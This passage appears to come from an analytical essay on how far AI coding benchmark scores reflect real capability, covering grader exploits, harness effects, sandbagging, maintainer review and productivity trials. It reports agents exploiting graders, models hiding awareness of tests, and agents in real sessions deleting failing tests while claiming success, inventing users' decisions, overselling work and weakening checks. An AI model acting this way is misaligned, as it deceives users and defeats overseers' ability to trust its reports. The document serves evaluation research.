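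It makes sense to record such an attempt as a failure at the intended work and, if the exploit was difficult, as separate evidence about security skills. Counting the exploit toward a coding score would suggest that the model can do a long research task when it has only shown that it can break into the grader.

Even a difficult exploit would not show that a model could carry out sabotage unnoticed, since the evaluators noticed the exploit. METR found it reassuring that Sol's misbehavior was so overt and that OpenAI had detected and shared incidents of it. METR reasoned that OpenAI would probably also catch more worrying tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. But it would be more concerned if future models showed much less misbehavior, because they might have learned to hide it.

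According to Transformer, the evaluator Apollo Research found that Sol mentioned far less often than GPT-5.5 that it was being tested. OpenAI cautioned that Sol may have recognized tests less often, or may have recognized them without saying so.

A model that never exploits a test may still be able to. Ordinary coding runs don't separate a model's ability to exploit tests from its tendency to do so. To measure the ability, an evaluator has to explicitly ask for exploits on tasks designed for that purpose.

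### How to detect a shared exploit

Comparing models cannot reveal an exploit they all share, so the evidence has to come from the tasks or from the agents' work. The simplest check is to run an agent that does nothing. Its true success rate is zero, so any pass is a grading error. On the customer-service benchmark where a do-nothing agent passed 38 percent of airline tasks, Zhu and colleagues found that it passed only 6 percent of retail tasks. An agent that output all the data available to it passed 40 percent of the airline tasks and 9.6 percent of the retail tasks. The do-nothing agent's scores did not change with the number of runs, so repeating the test would not have exposed the fault.

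For a coding benchmark, the equivalent is to submit the repository unchanged. This finds tests that were already passing but misses exploits that require action, such as looking up the fix. An agent told to pass without solving the task can find more of those exploits. Both checks show what the grader allows, which may differ from what ordinary agents do. For example, subtracting 38 points from the GPT-4o agent's airline score would make no sense, because that score was below 38 percent.

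Evaluators can get a more direct estimate by running the same models on the original tasks and on repaired twins, which are copies with the loophole closed. If a model has an honest rate of 0.40 and exploits 30 percent of tasks whether or not it could solve them honestly, its pass rate should fall from 0.58 to 0.40. With 100 independent attempts on each version, the margin of error around that 18-point drop is about 14 points. Distinguishing a 5-point drop from zero would take about 750 attempts on each version, though matching the attempts by task can reduce that number.

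The repair must not make the intended work harder or easier. Cutting off the internet prevents an agent from copying the published fix, but also from reading documentation that an engineer would use. Roth and colleagues note that 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 are revised versions, so scores on these could be compared with scores on the originals. If the same models scored lower on the revised tasks but did as well as before on the other 61, exploits in the originals would be one explanation, although a revision may also correct an unfair task.

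Closing one loophole may lead agents to another. The procedure in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) therefore reruns each repaired task and reviews the new attempts the same way as the old ones. It also distinguishes an unearned pass from a violation, which requires evidence of deliberate exploitation. Unearned passes are the relevant category for measuring capability, since an accidental shortcut inflates a score just as much as a deliberate one.

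Some developers already use repaired tasks for their published results. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) states that models could exploit all four of its agentic benchmarks by using leaked project histories or searching the web for solutions. The developers removed the leaked histories, ran all their models on the repaired versions and found no significant exploitation in a later review. They reported only the scores from the repaired versions, so readers cannot tell how much the leaks would have raised them.

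Another design grades the same attempt twice. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), the agent can read one scorer, and sometimes edit it, while an independent evaluator in a separate environment recalculates the result on data the agent cannot reach. A large difference between the two results suggests an exploit, but it can also come from honest work that overfits the available data. The closest equivalent for submissions that have already passed is to add tests and grade them again. In the audit by Yao and colleagues, one agent writes tests for unchecked requirements before it has seen any attempt, which keeps it from targeting one model's mistakes.

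Plotting pass rates against human working time can reveal exploits that none of these methods were designed to catch. Honest success should fall toward zero on very long tasks, but if the exploit rate f does not depend on task length, the pass rate levels off at f. A model with a four-hour horizon and a slope of 1 should pass about 5 percent of 32-hour tasks. With a 30 percent exploit rate, it would pass 33 percent. The test needs tasks much longer than the model's horizon, which METR no longer has for the best models. A model with an 11-hour horizon should still pass about 20 percent of 30-hour tasks without exploits.

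Individual tasks can also stand out because models pass them far more often than their length would suggest, but the human completion time assigned to a task may be wrong. METR estimates that 80 percent of human attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length. Where METR had to estimate the time, the corresponding factor is four.

A real improvement can also look suspicious, so a surprising pass rate is a reason to read the transcripts but not yet evidence of an exploit. Claude Opus 4.6 did much better than Opus 4.5 on several public machine-learning tasks, going from 0 to 100 percent on one of them. Excluding all the public tasks lowered Opus 4.6's time horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the tasks, and METR thought the high scores looked legitimate because the model was generally good at this kind of optimization.

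Transcript review can identify an exploit even if every model uses it. Reviewers should draw passing runs at random from all the models, because looking only at surprising scores would miss an exploit that raises every model's score. If they found no exploits in 100 such runs, the true share of passing runs that use one could still be as high as 3 percent at 95 percent confidence, or 6 percent if reviewers catch only half of the exploits.

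Reviewers also have to check the agent's account against its code. When a grader flagged runs by Claude Fable 5.2 as cheating, peralice at first suspected the grader was wrong, because the model's descriptions of its solutions sounded honest. But the code used different numbers from those in the descriptions, and the difference changed what the solutions did.

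## Effects of the harness, the budget and the model's effort

Exploits mostly raise scores, but a poorly matched harness, a small budget or a model that does not try can lower them, so that the evaluator records a failure on a task the model could do. Researchers have measured the effects of harness and budget by changing them while keeping the model and tasks the same.

### One model in several harnesses

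On the Terminal-Bench leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.6 scores between 58.0 and 79.8 percent across nine harnesses. *Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) uses this range to argue that a coding score belongs to the model and harness together. The model is the same in every entry, so its capability cannot explain the differences, which are as large as those between model generations. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, the harness is a source of method variance. Gorinova and colleagues want leaderboards to require the harness version and other setup details, plus at least one comparison in which something other than the model changes.

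Leaderboard comparisons are not controlled experiments, however. Developers can tune a harness to the benchmark, and some high scores may include exploits, as jumploops found with a home-made harness for GPT-5.6 Sol. The lowest of the nine scores came from Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, so a model developer's harness does not necessarily get the best performance from its model.

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran 21,730 attempts by nine models on nine benchmarks of coding, web browsing, science and customer service. On two benchmarks, they compared a general-purpose harness with one designed for the task. The specialized harness did better in 11 of 12 comparisons on a small version of SWE-bench Verified, and in 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce published research. If the harnesses were equally good and the comparisons independent,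 the specialized harness would win at least that many comparisons 0.3 percent of the time on SWE-bench and 7 percent of the time on CORE-Bench. On a web-browsing test, Claude models did better in one harness and OpenAI models in another, so the choice of harness could affect which company ranks higher.

In transcripts from three of the benchmarks, agents met an obstacle in the environment, such as a crashing browser or missing software, in roughly 40 percent of failed tasks. They might have failed some of those tasks anyway.

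### Harness changes compared with reruns

Many studies run each combination of model and harness only once, so random variation can look like an effect of the harness. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) cite an experiment in which the scores of ten runs of one unchanged setup on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 6 points. They therefore compared switching harnesses with rerunning the same setup, using seven models in three harnesses: Claude Code, OpenCode and the minimal mini-SWE-agent.

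On 45 hard tasks, changing the harness altered the outcome of 13 percent of tasks at the median, the same share as a rerun. Changing the model altered 26 percent. On a larger set of 445 tasks, which four of the models attempted, eight of twelve comparisons between harnesses ruled out a gap of more than 5 points. The results for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on this larger set show that a single run can mislead. In its first run, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another. In its second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a difference that was statistically significant in that run but not when Liu and Han combined the two runs.

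The harness had a large effect on some models' scores. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other harnesses on the larger set, probably because OpenCode did not let the model continue a response that had reached the length limit. On the hard tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, passed 36 to 38 of the 45 hard tasks in every harness.

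Dan and colleagues found a similar pattern in their revision of SWE-Bench Pro. The task explained 32 percent of the variance in outcomes, the model 2.7 percent and the harness 0.3 percent. Yet one model, Inkling, scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in one harness than in the other two. The choice of harness can therefore have almost no effect on average and still cause a large error in the score of the model a developer is about to release.

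How a harness connects to the benchmark may affect scores more than the harness's design does. In another study that Liu and Han cite, the same harness scored 19.1 percent with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4 percent with a full one. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found that typical failures also varied with the harness. Both models it tested tended to run out of turns in one harness and out of time in another.

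Harnesses may matter less for newer models, but the evidence is limited. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists SWE-bench Verified scores from 52.8 to 63.7 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in three harnesses, and 74.2 and 76.2 percent for Gemini 3 Pro in two. However, these scores come from different sources, and Claude Opus 4.6's scores on Terminal-Bench vary widely across harnesses, which suggests the opposite.

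METR (2026) checked whether its own simple harnesses were lowering the time horizons it measured. For Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code gave a longer horizon than METR's harness in 50.7 percent of bootstrap samples (repeated random draws from the results), so neither harness was clearly better. For GPT-5, OpenAI's harness Codex gave a longer horizon than METR's in only 14.5 percent. The test may have been somewhat unfair to the companies' harnesses, because METR had adapted them and still considered them rough, and because they are designed for working with a person. For example, GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering the user more help, although the test had no user.

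### Token budgets and reasoning effort

Evaluators usually limit how many tokens (short pieces of text) a model may read and write in each attempt. If the success rate is still rising at the limit, the score is a lower bound on what the model can do. *More compute, more capability*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found that raising the limit from 1 to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25 percent on Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro.

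The gain from a larger token budget depends on the starting budget. In AISI's technical paper *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) estimated that published SWE-Bench Pro evaluations allow between about 0.5 and 16 million tokens. Raising the budget from 16 to 30 million added only 0.3 points. On Terminal-Bench, raising it from 7.3 million, the top of the usual range, to 10 million added 1.3 points. A low score with a budget at the top of the usual range is therefore much better evidence that a model can't do these tasks than a low score with a budget at the bottom.

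Allowing several submissions made more difference. Success rose by 14.4 points on SWE-Bench Pro and 10.4 on Terminal-Bench between the first submission and the best result. Models that were not told whether their answers were correct still gained 12.7 and 8.4 points. But McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as a success if any submission was correct, so a user who couldn't recognize the correct one would gain less.

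Budgets had a greater effect on AISI's cybersecurity tasks. The length of task that the best models complete 80 percent of the time (their time horizon) rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. AISI found that the tokens a task requires grow roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person needs, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. Newer models also gain more from a large budget, so time horizons grow about 60 percent faster over time when measured at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. At that ratio, a horizon that doubles every five months with the smaller budget would double about every three with the larger one. If coding benchmarks behaved the same way, a fixed budget could hide an acceleration that a threshold like Anthropic's is supposed to detect.

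More reasoning does not reliably raise scores. Kapoor and colleagues compared lower and higher reasoning settings in 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark, and the higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21. They report this in their abstract as reduced accuracy in most runs, but the 21 include ties. Their high setting for Claude models was only 4,096 tokens, while McFadyen and colleagues allowed 16,000 per model call. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about what today's models could do with much more reasoning.

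These settings also interact. *Harness or Model?* (2026) describes an experiment in which shortening old tool results roughly doubled the share of target tests a model fixed when its working context was small, but had almost no effect when the context was large. An evaluator who tests one setting at a time could miss the best combination.

### What a rule-out argument needs

A benchmark score usually measures a model in one configuration. A rule-out argument has to cover the best performance a capable user could get from the model, so a single better configuration can defeat it.

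Suppose a developer requires stronger safeguards for any model that can pass half of a set of 200 research-engineering tasks. Harness A ends an attempt whenever a response reaches the length limit, and the model passes 80 tasks, or 40 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 33 to 47 percent. Harness B prompts the model to continue instead. The model then passes 40 tasks it failed in A but fails 10 it passed, for a total of 110, or 55 percent. The choice of harness therefore determines whether the model meets the threshold for stronger safeguards. A user who ran both harnesses and could recognize a correct result would succeed on 120 tasks, or 60 percent. The interval for harness A reflects only the uncertainty from the limited number of tasks, not the effect of changing the harness.

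The best configuration also depends on who might cause the harm. McFadyen and colleagues point out that results at large budgets help assess the risk from well-resourced actors, while results at small budgets help assess the risk of misuse by people with fewer resources.

Nobody can test every configuration, so a safety argument based on measured capability needs a margin for the untested ones. METR judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max posed little risk of automating AI research, partly because its estimated time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a confidence interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Even if a better harness had doubled that estimate, it would have been under five and a half hours, far shorter than a research project.

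That margin has since shrunk. In September 2026, METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. Outside evaluators also have little time to look for better configurations. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and relied mainly on background trends and information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks.

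### Failures that repeat

Rerunning a test reduces random error but not errors that the setup causes in every run. Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, ran four models five times on each of 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks. GPT-5 submitted a patch in every run, but only 44 percent of its patches passed. On 19 tasks, all five of its patches failed. Llama 4 also submitted five failing patches on 33 tasks, Claude 4.5 Sonnet on 7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 4. Monitoring only whether the agent finished, or how consistently it behaved, would not reveal these failures.

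Five failures on one task do not prove that the model can't do it. A model that succeeds 45 percent of the time would fail five times in a row 5 percent of the time. However, nearly every task in the experiment had either five passes or five failures, so chance explains few of the repeated failures.

Mehta argues that the models kept misinterpreting a task in the same way, because the failed patches for a task were much more alike than patches for different tasks. That comparison is weak, since any two patches for the same task are likely to change similar code. Faults in the tasks could also explain some of the failures. There were eight tasks out of 50 (16 percent) that no model ever passed, and OpenAI's engineers had found serious faults in at least 16.4 percent of the full benchmark.

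The harness is another possible cause, because every run used mini-SWE-agent. GPT-5 took 10.5 steps on average, compared with 53.3 for Claude. A prompt to write a failing test before editing raised GPT-5's average to 17.2 steps but left its success rate at 44 percent. Other harnesses or larger changes to the prompt might have had a larger effect.

Consistent failure also limits what a user can gain by trying again. A model with a 12 percent pass rate has a 72 percent chance of success within ten attempts only if it has the same chance on every task. If it always passes 12 percent of the tasks and always fails the rest, extra attempts add nothing. The average pass rate is the same in both cases, so an evaluator needs results for each task to tell them apart.

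### Deliberate underperformance and awareness of tests

A model might also fail because it is not trying, which evaluators call sandbagging. They look for signs of it in transcripts and, where the developer gives them access, in the reasoning a model writes before it acts.

For GPT-5, METR had another AI model review this reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. The review also detected many cases of cheating, which shows that the reasoning could reveal some unwanted behavior. OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident that the measured capabilities were not misleading. In a separate experiment, METR found that when a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, a monitor could almost always tell from that reasoning that the model had used it. This is encouraging for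 complex behavior, but doesn't show that a monitor would catch every deliberate failure.

By early 2026, AI systems were typically aware of being tested and behaved better during tests, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). The report also warns that capable models may hold back in other evaluations, and METR had improved its automated checks for this. According to Ivanov, Apollo Research said it could not properly evaluate the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6, citing the model's strong awareness of being tested.

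Anthropic also examined Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity, which can show awareness of being tested that the written reasoning omits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that such awareness appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43 percent of transcripts from an automated behavioral audit, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behavior.

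These findings mostly concern conduct, and none shows a model failing coding tasks on purpose. Awareness would undermine a rule-out argument only if it made the model perform below its ability.

Reading models' reasoning may become a less reliable way to check for sandbagging. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), notes that much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from reading models' reasoning, and warns that competition may push developers toward designs without human-readable reasoning. Apollo Research cautions that reasoning about oversight may not remain visible even in models that still write their reasoning out. METR had access to the raw reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol and the visible reasoning of Mythos 5.1, but if models stop writing down thoughts about sandbagging or oversight, finding none will be weaker evidence that a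 low score reflects a lack of ability.

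## Whether passing code is useful to developers

A developer who asks an agent to fix a bug wants code that the project can keep, and hidden tests check only some of the requirements for that. The third claim in the chain is that a pass rate reflects what a model could do in real software projects. Criterion evidence, such as whether a maintainer accepts the code, helps test this claim.

### Expert review of agents' patches

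METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a small first comparison, on 18 issues from two large open-source projects. The projects' own developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per issue. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the developers' tests in 38 percent of its attempts. METR then read one patch for each of 15 issues and found none that a maintainer could have merged (added to the project's main code) without further work.

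Four of the 15 patches had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar errors, and one did not correctly implement what the issue asked for. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish such a patch, about a third of the time the whole job had taken. The sample is very small, however. Even if maintainers would accept half of all passing patches, a sample of four would contain no acceptable one about 6 percent of the time. The reviewers were not the projects' maintainers, and they knew that an agent had written the code.

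In March, METR (2026) published a larger study that dealt with most of these problems. Four active maintainers reviewed 296 patches from five models. The maintainers came from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified. The main comparison covered 95 issues. METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and did not tell the maintainers where any patch came from. The blinding was imperfect, because AI code has a recognizable style and a maintainer might remember an old patch.

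The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of the human patches, although all of them had originally been merged. METR therefore scored the models relative to that baseline, so a model with a 34 percent acceptance rate gets an adjusted score of 50 percent. On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below the pass rate on the hidden tests, and the unadjusted rate was 34.9 points below it. These gaps imply that the agents passed the tests on about 58 percent of issues and that maintainers would have merged their patches on about 23 percent, or 33 percent after the adjustment.

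The baseline comes from 47 patches, so its 95 percent interval runs from about 54 to 80 percent. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. The adjusted gap would be about 16 points at the low end of that interval and about 29 points at the high end.

METR also assumed that maintainers would refuse every patch that failed the tests. OpenAI audited the same benchmark and found many tests that reject correct work, which gives some reason to doubt this assumption. METR checked it by having the maintainers review 31 failing patches on 27 issues. They found valid patches on only one issue. But METR did not choose those patches at random, and one issue in 27 is compatible with a true rate as high as 19 percent. If maintainers would accept 19 percent of failing patches, about half of the adjusted gap would disappear.

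The gap differed between projects, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Pytest and Sphinx each had only one reviewer, so the project's effect on the gap can't be separated from the reviewer's.

### How far the gap moves a capability estimate

METR converted both sets of results into time horizons, using the difficulty estimates that come with SWE-bench Verified.

| Model | Horizon by hidden tests | Horizon by maintainers |
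|---|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

METR calculates that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon is roughly seven times as long when measured by tests as when measured by maintainers' decisions. Part of that difference may come from the maintainers' general strictness. If an agent's passing patches were exactly as good as the human ones, maintainers would accept 68 percent of them at every task length. That acceptance rate alone would halve an unadjusted horizon on METR's curve with a slope of 1, and cut it to a quarter with a slope of 0.5.

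Ranking the models by maintainers' decisions instead of test scores also changes their order. GPT-5 is second by test scores but tied for last by maintainers' decisions, and METR found its code quality substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic models. The estimates are rough because SWE-bench Verified has a narrow range of task lengths and METR had to extrapolate beyond that range.

The study is much weaker evidence about trends. Acceptance rose more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 points a year (standard error 5.5). When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1). The newest model in the study is also more than a year old, so there is no basis for subtracting 24 points from a current model's score.

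### Trials with and without AI

Passing every check does not guarantee that a patch saves time, because the developer may have to study it for an hour first, and a patch that needs some repair can still be worth having. Randomized trials measure the effect on developers' time directly. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial with 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed real issues they wanted to resolve, and for nearly every issue a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI. They completed 246 issues. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

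The developers took 19 percent longer to complete issues when they could use AI, with a 95 percent interval from 2 to 39 percent. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterward they still believed it had cut it by 20 percent. This is a reason to be cautious about safety decisions that rely on staff estimates of how much a model helps them, as Anthropic's decision about Claude Opus 4.6 largely did.

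Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. Developers lost more time on issues they knew well, for example, and they accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions. The projects were large, with over a million lines of code on average and strict standards that nobody had fully written down. Becker and colleagues warned against extending the result to new projects or unfamiliar code, where they thought AI might well save time.

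METR started a second trial in August 2025, in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that AI had cut the original developers' time by 18 percent, with an interval from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more. For the new developers the saving was 4 percent, with an interval from 15 percent less time to 9 percent more. Both intervals include no effect, but METR thought that the estimates were probably too low because of who took part and which tasks they submitted.

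By then many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some declined to join METR's study. Of those who joined, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer avoided issues that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also lowered the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to accept working without AI.

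Random assignment cannot correct for bias in which tasks developers submit, because they choose the tasks before assignment. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. With AI, five of them take nine hours each and the other five take three. AI would save 40 percent of the total time. If the developer submits only the first five, even a perfect trial will show a saving of 10 percent.

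Timing the work has also become harder. Some developers started an agent on one task and worked on something else while they waited, so the hours they recorded for each task no longer matched the time they spent on it. METR is changing the design for these reasons. One option is to assign each developer to work either entirely with AI or entirely without it, which would stop people from withholding tasks but make it even harder to recruit those who depend on AI most.

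The 19 percent slowdown therefore applies to early 2025 tools used by developers who knew their projects unusually well. It does not estimate how current agents affect developers, and even the second trial mostly covers agents from late 2025.

A much larger trial, *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (Bennett et al., 2026), took place in August 2026. According to its registration, it randomly assigned 6,806 employees of an IT services firm in India to work with no AI, with GitHub Copilot limited to a weaker Claude model, or with Copilot and several Claude models. Employees without coding skills always received AI. Participants had seven hours for 14 tasks in an application whose source code had never been online. For half the tasks they received a formal specification, and for the other half an interview in which a non-technical colleague explained what was needed.

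The same models also attempt every task alone, so the researchers can separate what a person adds from what the model can do unaided. The registration contains no results yet. The trial will measure whether AI helps people pass hidden tests, but not whether the firm would keep the resulting code. The researchers removed any task that the strongest model solved on its first attempt, so the trial may understate how much AI helps with ordinary work.

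Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports a trial in which Anthropic gave two months of access to Claude Code to 400 randomly chosen social scientists who had not yet adopted coding agents. Six months after the trial began, they had started 14 percent more empirical projects than the control group, but had not submitted or posted more papers. Six months is a short time to finish a paper, so the extra projects may still lead to papers.

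### Code written and software delivered

Companies' own records cover far more people than the trials but lack random assignment. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers between January and April 2026. They estimated that engineers who adopted Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI merged about 24 percent more pull requests (proposed code changes) than they otherwise would have. The engineers already had AI in their code editors, so the estimate covers only the added effect of command-line agents. But the engineers chose whether to adopt the agents, and those who expected a busy spring may have been more likely to do so.

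A merged pull request has passed a colleague's review, so it is a better outcome measure than a test result. The number of merged pull requests is still a weak measure of value, as Murphy-Hill and colleagues acknowledge, because a developer can split one change into three pull requests.

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used records from 718 firms to compare those that adopted AI early with those that adopted it later or not at all. After firms adopted agents, their engineers added 30 percent more lines of code and opened 23 percent more pull requests. But neither the number of issues the firms resolved nor the number of larger projects they completed rose significantly. The estimates rule out an increase in output of more than 12 percent.

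Chen and Stratton trace the difference to code review. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. They found no sign that firms had simply taken on bigger issues. The result depends on the assumption that early and late adopters would otherwise have followed similar trends. The data end in March 2026.

The need for more revision fits what METR's maintainers found. The longer reviews are harder to interpret as evidence about the agents, because a firm's output will stall if code arrives faster than people can read it, even when all the code is good.

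### Misreporting in ordinary use

Experiments on exploits don't show whether agents behave the same way when they work for real users. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined about 8,600 coding sessions for two related behaviors, overselling and monitor evasion. An agent oversells when it describes its work as more complete or better checked than the record supports. It evades monitoring when it weakens tests or reviews without permission. The sessions came from SWE-chat, a public dataset, and from staff at Transluce, the research organization where Zhang works.

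Claude Opus 5 judged each session against a rubric, and GPT-5.6 Sol then argued against every case that Opus rated severe. A severe case had to be flagrant or have serious consequences. In SWE-chat, 1.9 percent of sessions contained severe monitor evasion and 1.8 percent contained severe overselling. In Transluce's own sessions, the rates were 0.0 and 0.1 percent, respectively.

Zhang's summary gives a rate of around 2 percent for each behavior, but that figure covers only SWE-chat. Across both sources, the rate is about 1.1 percent. The difference between the sources is much too large to be chance, so the rate must depend heavily on the users, their tasks or the models they choose. Zhang warns against comparing models on these data because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions.

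In one session, an agent converting a set of tests deleted one that kept failing. It noted the deletion in its reasoning but told the user that it had converted the tests. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* gives a worked example of an agent that was supposed to ask a user about design decisions. The tool for asking was broken and returned 16 empty answers. The agent invented a choice each time and saved the choices as the user's decisions.

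These cases closely resemble what agents do in tests, and they occurred where nobody had planted a shortcut, so they are good evidence that artificial tasks alone do not explain such behavior. But the rates cannot be compared with exploit rates on benchmarks such as ImpossibleBench, because most real tasks can be done honestly and most real sessions have no hidden grader. Transluce also designed its procedure to avoid false alarms about severe cases, so it may have missed some of them.

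Milder misreporting is more common. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 20,574 sessions, including 5,785 from SWE-chat, and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. In 22.6 percent of the episodes, the agent had misreported its own work. Because a session could include several such episodes, they occurred in at most 18 percent of sessions. About nine in ten episodes of all kinds resulted only in extra work for the developer or lost trust. Episodes became rarer over time, but misreporting made up a growing share of them.

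Tang and colleagues could count only problems that developers noticed and complained about. They would have missed false reports that users believed, the most damaging kind, and developers who deleted an agent's work without complaining. Such deletions may happen often, since an earlier study they cite found that only 44 percent of agent-written code survived into final commits (saved versions of the project).

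### From usefulness to capability

Maintainers refuse patches for failing to meet standards, such as consistent naming and thorough documentation, that would not matter to someone building a harmful tool. METR says these standards might also matter less when agents do the later work on the code, because agents read quickly and cost little, but it thinks this is somewhat unlikely for large projects.

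METR's data partly show how much of the gap comes from patches that only needed polish. METR asked the maintainers how close each patch was to being mergeable, as a percentage, and counted those above 80 percent as successes. About 85 percent of the human patches meet this looser standard. Under it, the unadjusted gap falls from 34.9 to 23.8 points, so roughly a third of the gap consists of patches that were nearly finished. The rest includes code that broke something else or did not solve the problem, which would hinder a harmful project as much as a harmless one.

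Feedback could make more of the agents' passing code useful to developers. An agent that omits documentation, for example, may need only a one-sentence comment to add it. The agents in METR's study had one attempt, while a human contributor normally revises their code after reading the reviewer's comments. METR therefore does not claim that its results show a limit on what the models can do.

The productivity trials are even further from a measure of the agent, because the result depends on how fast the person is without it. Suppose a developer spends c minutes instructing an agent and checking its work, the agent succeeds with probability p, and otherwise the developer does the job by hand in T minutes. The expected time with the agent is

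c + (1 − p)T

so the agent saves time only if pT is greater than c. Take the February fault in the calendar library, with c at 15 minutes and p at 0.6. A maintainer who could repair it in 20 minutes would need 23 on average with the agent, a slowdown of 15 percent. A newcomer who needed three hours would take 87 minutes, a saving of 52 percent. The agent is equally capable in both cases.

Evaluators therefore cannot conclude from a slowdown that a model lacks a skill, or from a speedup that it could do the work alone. Autocompletion, for example, can make a programmer faster even though it cannot finish any task by itself.

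This evidence is most useful for claims about level, specifically how much a model's unaided first attempt is worth in a mature project. A threshold based on whether models could replace engineers depends partly on that, since colleagues have to build on what a replacement writes. With more reviewers, maintainers' decisions could also support rankings of models. Trends are harder to measure because the tools keep changing, as does the group of people willing to work without them.

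The evidence gives almost no support to a rule-out argument. Suppose 58 percent of a model's patches pass hidden tests but maintainers would merge only 23 percent. An evaluator who treats the lower number as the model's capability assumes that a determined user would reject untidy code and would not ask for a second draft. METR proposes a study that would compare how long agents and people take to produce a finished patch, including review and revision. If agents produced an acceptable patch after one or two rounds of comments, the 23 percent would mostly reflect the limit of a single attempt. If they still failed after ten rounds, the figure would be much stronger evidence that they cannot produce acceptable patches.

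## Coding scores compared with the pace of AI research

Thresholds on automated research concern how much AI speeds up its own development, which no coding test measures. Data on that speedup would be the most relevant criterion evidence for a coding score. Nobody can measure it directly, so developers and evaluators infer it from staff opinions, counts of code, and indices that are themselves fitted to benchmark scores.

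### A survey of 16 people

Anthropic's February 2026 decision about Claude Opus 4.6 rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. In May, METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It objected to the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as negative.

The miscount hardly matters statistically. If all 16 people had answered no, up to 17 percent of similar staff might still disagree, at 95 percent confidence. With 15 answers, the limit is 18 percent. Biased answers are a bigger problem because a larger sample does not remove them. METR cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. For instance, the developers in its first trial believed AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

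METR also thought the argument overlooked that a model could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. For example, a model might double every researcher's speed without being able to replace any of them.

METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low if it had relied on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own evaluations and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated research in any key domain. Such evidence comes too late to inform a release decision. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic had also relied on internal research evaluations and monitoring for signs of acceleration, neither of which was public. METR recommended that the company report more early-warning indicators.

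### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

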